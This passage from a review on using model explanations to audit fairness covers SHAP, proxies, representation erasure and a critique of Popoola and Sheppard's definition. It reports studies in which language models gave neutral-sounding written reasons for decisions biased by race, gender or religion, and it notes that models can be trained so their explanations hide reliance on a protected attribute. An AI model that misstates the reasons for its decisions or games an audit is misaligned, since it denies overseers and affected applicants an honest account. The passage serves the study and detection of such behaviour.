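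Even the conditional version of SHAP can miss a difference between groups. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, so the first group has values of −2 or 2 and the second has −1 or 1. If the model's score is the feature itself, both versions of SHAP assign the protected attribute a value of zero for everyone, because the average score is zero in each group. But with a cut-off of 1.5, the model accepts half of the first group and nobody from the second.

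### Whether readers recognise a proxy

An explanation that lists a proxy helps readers judge fairness only if they know that the feature is a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where 350 people judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The participants saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women, so that it predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college.

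Explanations that listed gender made participants more likely to notice the unfairness, but those that listed the university had no significant effect on perceived fairness. Participants who saw either kind of explanation accepted fewer women than those who saw only the predictions, so noticing the bias was not enough to correct it.

The researchers then told participants that the model was biased and, in some conditions, which universities were associated with women. Among participants who saw the university, this information made decisions fairer only when they were given explanations as well as predictions. A lender that drops the sex column should therefore tell readers which remaining features correlate with sex.

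### Comparing the groups' explanations

An auditor can also compare the explanations for many women with those for many men. Mougan and colleagues train a classifier, called an Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict the protected attribute from people's SHAP values. If the explanations are independent of the group, the audited model's predictions must be too, because each prediction is the average prediction plus the person's SHAP values. But the predictions can be independent of the group even when the explanations are not, because differences in contributions can cancel out, as in the networks that Özbulak and colleagues studied.

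The inspector can ignore group information that the model does not use. In a simulation, one of three features was correlated with the protected attribute but had no effect on the outcome. A classifier trained on the features themselves could predict the attribute, but the inspector's AUROC stayed near 0.5.

An inspector that beats chance does not prove that the model treats the groups differently in the ordinary sense of "treats", although Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that it does. In the lender example, the SHAP value for income is income on another scale. If incomes are normally distributed within each sex, an inspector would reach an AUROC of about 0.79, the same as a probe on income. Yet the model applies one rule to everyone, so a woman and a man with the same income and job history get the same score and explanation. The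 inspector detects that women earn less and that the model uses income. Whether this counts as unequal treatment depends on whether the lender may fairly use income.

### Dropping proxies and replacing the model

If the lender also drops income and every other proxy, the remaining features keep their ordinary meanings. If these features taken together, and not just individually, are independent of sex, scores and explanations have the same distributions for women and men.

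The lender also has to retrain the model, and an explanation of the new model does not explain the old one. For example, after Balagopalan and colleagues removed most of the intensive-care features, a GAM approximated the retrained network better than it had approximated the original. The higher fidelity does not show how the original network used the removed features, so it cannot help a patient who wants to know why that network flagged her.

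If we know how often the two models agree, we can work out a minimum for how often an explanation of the new model matches the old model's labels, but not whether it gives the old model's reasons. For example, if an explanation matches the new model for 95% of people, and the new model matches the old one for 98%, the explanation must match the old model's label for at least 93%. But in the experiment by Begley and colleagues, two models with nearly identical predictions had different attributions to sex. Even for the model it explains, an explanation shows the correct parity gap only if its average signed error is the same in both groups.

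Comparing attributions is also a poor way to choose the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked seven versions of BERT and four ways of prompting a larger language model, Qwen3-4B, by how much importance explanations gave to words that name a group. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping those words in a few hundred validation comments and measuring how much the predictions changed. They suggest that debiasing changes the attributions, which makes them hard to compare between models.

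### Features adjusted for group

The lender could instead keep income but subtract the average for each applicant's sex. A woman who earns 48 then has an adjusted income of +8, and a man who earns 48 has −2. With the same weight of 0.8, adjusted income raises her score by 6.4 points and lowers his by 1.6, so the two applicants get opposite explanations for the same income.

Both explanations are faithful, but "income" now means income compared with others of the same sex. The adjusted model is identical to one that receives ordinary income and sex:

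$$0.8 \times (\text{income} - \text{group average}) = 0.8 \times \text{income} + 8 \times \text{woman} - 40$$

Here, "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The interventional SHAP values depend on which inputs the analyst lists.

| Inputs listed | Woman earning 48 | Man earning 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted income | +6.4 | −1.6 |
| Ordinary income and sex | +2.4 for income, +4.0 for sex | +2.4 for income, −4.0 for sex |

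An explanation that lists adjusted income doesn't show that the model uses sex through that feature. The adjustment makes the average scores of men and women equal by giving women eight more points than men with the same income and job history. People would disagree about whether this is fair, and readers cannot judge it if the explanation calls the feature "income".

The lender also has to know every new applicant's sex to make the adjustment. This may be impossible or illegal. Goyal and colleagues note that US law does not allow lenders to consider gender when allocating loans.

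*FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) changes only the training data. It matches each person with a similar person from the other group who had the same outcome. It then uses SHAP to find the features that make the prediction most sensitive to the protected attribute, replaces those features' values with the matched person's, and retrains the model. New applicants' data are not changed, so "income" in their explanations still refers to their actual income. However, developers need group labels for the training data, and the model learns partly from incomes that people did not have.

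### Erased vectors

After erasing sex from a learned vector, an analyst can attribute the prediction either to the vector's entries or to the original inputs. The first attribution is faithful to the final layer, but a doctor can do little with knowing that entry 117 raised the predicted risk by four points.

Erasure can also change what an entry means. In the earlier LEACE example, the second entry combined severity with sex before erasure but represented only severity afterwards. If the model uses this entry, an analyst who looks up its old meaning will wrongly conclude that the model uses sex.

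Attributing the prediction to the original inputs gives readable explanations, but they can include proxies even when the erasure works. Suppose lung capacity averages 4 litres in women and 5 in men, and height averages 165 and 175 cm. A network removes the average difference between the sexes by computing

$$\text{capacity} - 0.1 \times (\text{height} - 170)$$

This averages 4.5 for both sexes. With equal numbers of women and men, the SHAP values average as follows.

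| Input | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Lung capacity | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Height | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

Height gets a large attribution because the network uses it to cancel the difference in lung capacity. A reader who knows that height is a proxy for sex could mistake this correction for bias. Begley and colleagues found a similar pattern when they corrected an income model with adversarial training. The contributions of sex and relationship to the parity gap almost perfectly balanced those of marital status and other features.

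A proxy's attribution after erasure, whether zero or not, is therefore not evidence of whether the erasure worked. To check, the analyst has to probe the vectors or change the inputs and see whether the predictions change. A nonlinear probe may still recover group membership, because LEACE protects only against linear predictors.

### Written reasons from language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested erasure by giving language models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender and asking whether to interview the candidate. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

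The researchers then edited the models' internal vectors. For each attribute, they found the direction between the two groups' average vectors and moved every vector to the midpoint along it. The differences fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%.

The models could also infer race from a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. Removing names from a résumé would not prevent this. Editing the direction for race reduced the resulting bias, which suggests that the colleges affected decisions partly through race, not only through prestige. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions and did not reveal any of these biases, so an employer could not have used it to check whether the edit had worked.

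In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for such biases in seven language models that decided on job, loan and university applications. They changed one attribute at a time and tested for significant effects on the decisions. They counted a bias as unstated if the model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

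In the loan task, a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 points in at least one version of the test, again usually without citing gender. In many other tests, the models did cite the attribute. A model's written reasons can therefore reveal that it uses sex, but the absence of sex from those reasons doesn't show that the model ignored it.

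### Detecting bias after training has lowered the attributions

Some developers reduce bias by penalising a model during training whenever an explanation assigns importance to words that name a group. This will probably make the explanations look better, whether or not the predictions are fairer. Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations could still be used to detect bias in such models. They trained BERT to recognise hate speech, with penalties based on several explanation methods. They then swapped the race words in comments and checked whether predictions still changed more for comments with higher attributions on those words.

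| Method used to detect bias | Result after the training |
|---|---|
| Occlusion (deleting words) | Still reliable |
| Gradient methods that use the length of a word's vector of scores | Still reliable, except for Integrated Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Weaker when the penalty also used gradients |
| Attention, which uses the weights a network gives to words as it combines them | Much weaker, especially when the penalty also used attention |

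An auditor should therefore avoid the attribution method that the developers used in training, or a similar one. The results concern how attributions rank comments within one model. A low attribution on "Muslim" in a single comment does not show that the word had no effect, but the comments with the highest attributions are worth examining first.

Asking a language model to find the bias worked much less well than using gradient scores. Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and swapping race words changed those 86 by less than 0.1 points on average and the rest by 2.6 points. When the predictions were instead split by gradient score, swapping the words changed the higher-scoring half by 5.0 points on average and the other half by 0.1 points.

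### Can explanations certify fair reasoning?

Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc explanations, which an analyst computes for a finished model, can never certify that its reasoning is fair. They define explanations as fair if their distribution is the same in every group among people with the same task-relevant features:

$$P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}}, A=a) = P(E(X) \mid X_{\text{rel}}, A=b)$$

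They then state that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model whose explanations have the same distribution.

Their proof sketch does not establish this. It describes two models that have the same explanation for every person the auditor examines. But the definition depends only on people's explanations, relevant features and groups, so if the explanations are all the same, either both models meet it or neither does.

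The statement can be true if only the overall distributions of explanations have to match. One model's explanations might list income for half of the women and half of the men, and debt for everyone else. Another's might list income for all the women and debt for all the men. With equal numbers of women and men, the overall distributions are identical, but an auditor who knows each person's sex could tell the models apart.

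Developers can build a model that relies on a protected attribute but whose explanations conceal this. The definition cannot rule this out because it applies only to the explanations, not to how the model makes its predictions.

Popoola and Sheppard are also right that certifying a model as fair requires assumptions that the data cannot supply. Their definition excludes proxies from the task-relevant features, so someone has to decide which features are proxies. If income is a relevant feature, the lender's original model passes, because women and men with the same income and job history get the same explanation. If income is a proxy, the auditor compares women and men with the same job history, whatever their income, and the model fails because the SHAP value for income averages −4 for women and +4 for men. The data show that income is correlated with sex, but not why women earn less or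 whether the lender may rely on income. Any statistical test of fair reasoning has this problem, not only tests that use explanations.

An auditor needs fewer assumptions to show that a model uses sex when sex is one of its inputs. If changing only that input changes the prediction, the model uses it. When sex is not an input, the auditor has to decide what else about a female applicant would be different if she were a man, such as her income or college, and that requires causal assumptions.

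Popoola and Sheppard also cite a paper by Begley and colleagues as evidence that explanations are systematically worse for minorities. That paper is about dividing unfairness among features, so it is not good evidence for this claim.

Features that are jointly independent of sex would meet the definition no matter which of them count as relevant, as long as neither the model nor the explanation method receives sex as an input. This assurance would come from the features' independence, not from reading the explanations. On real data, probes can provide evidence of that independence but cannot prove it.
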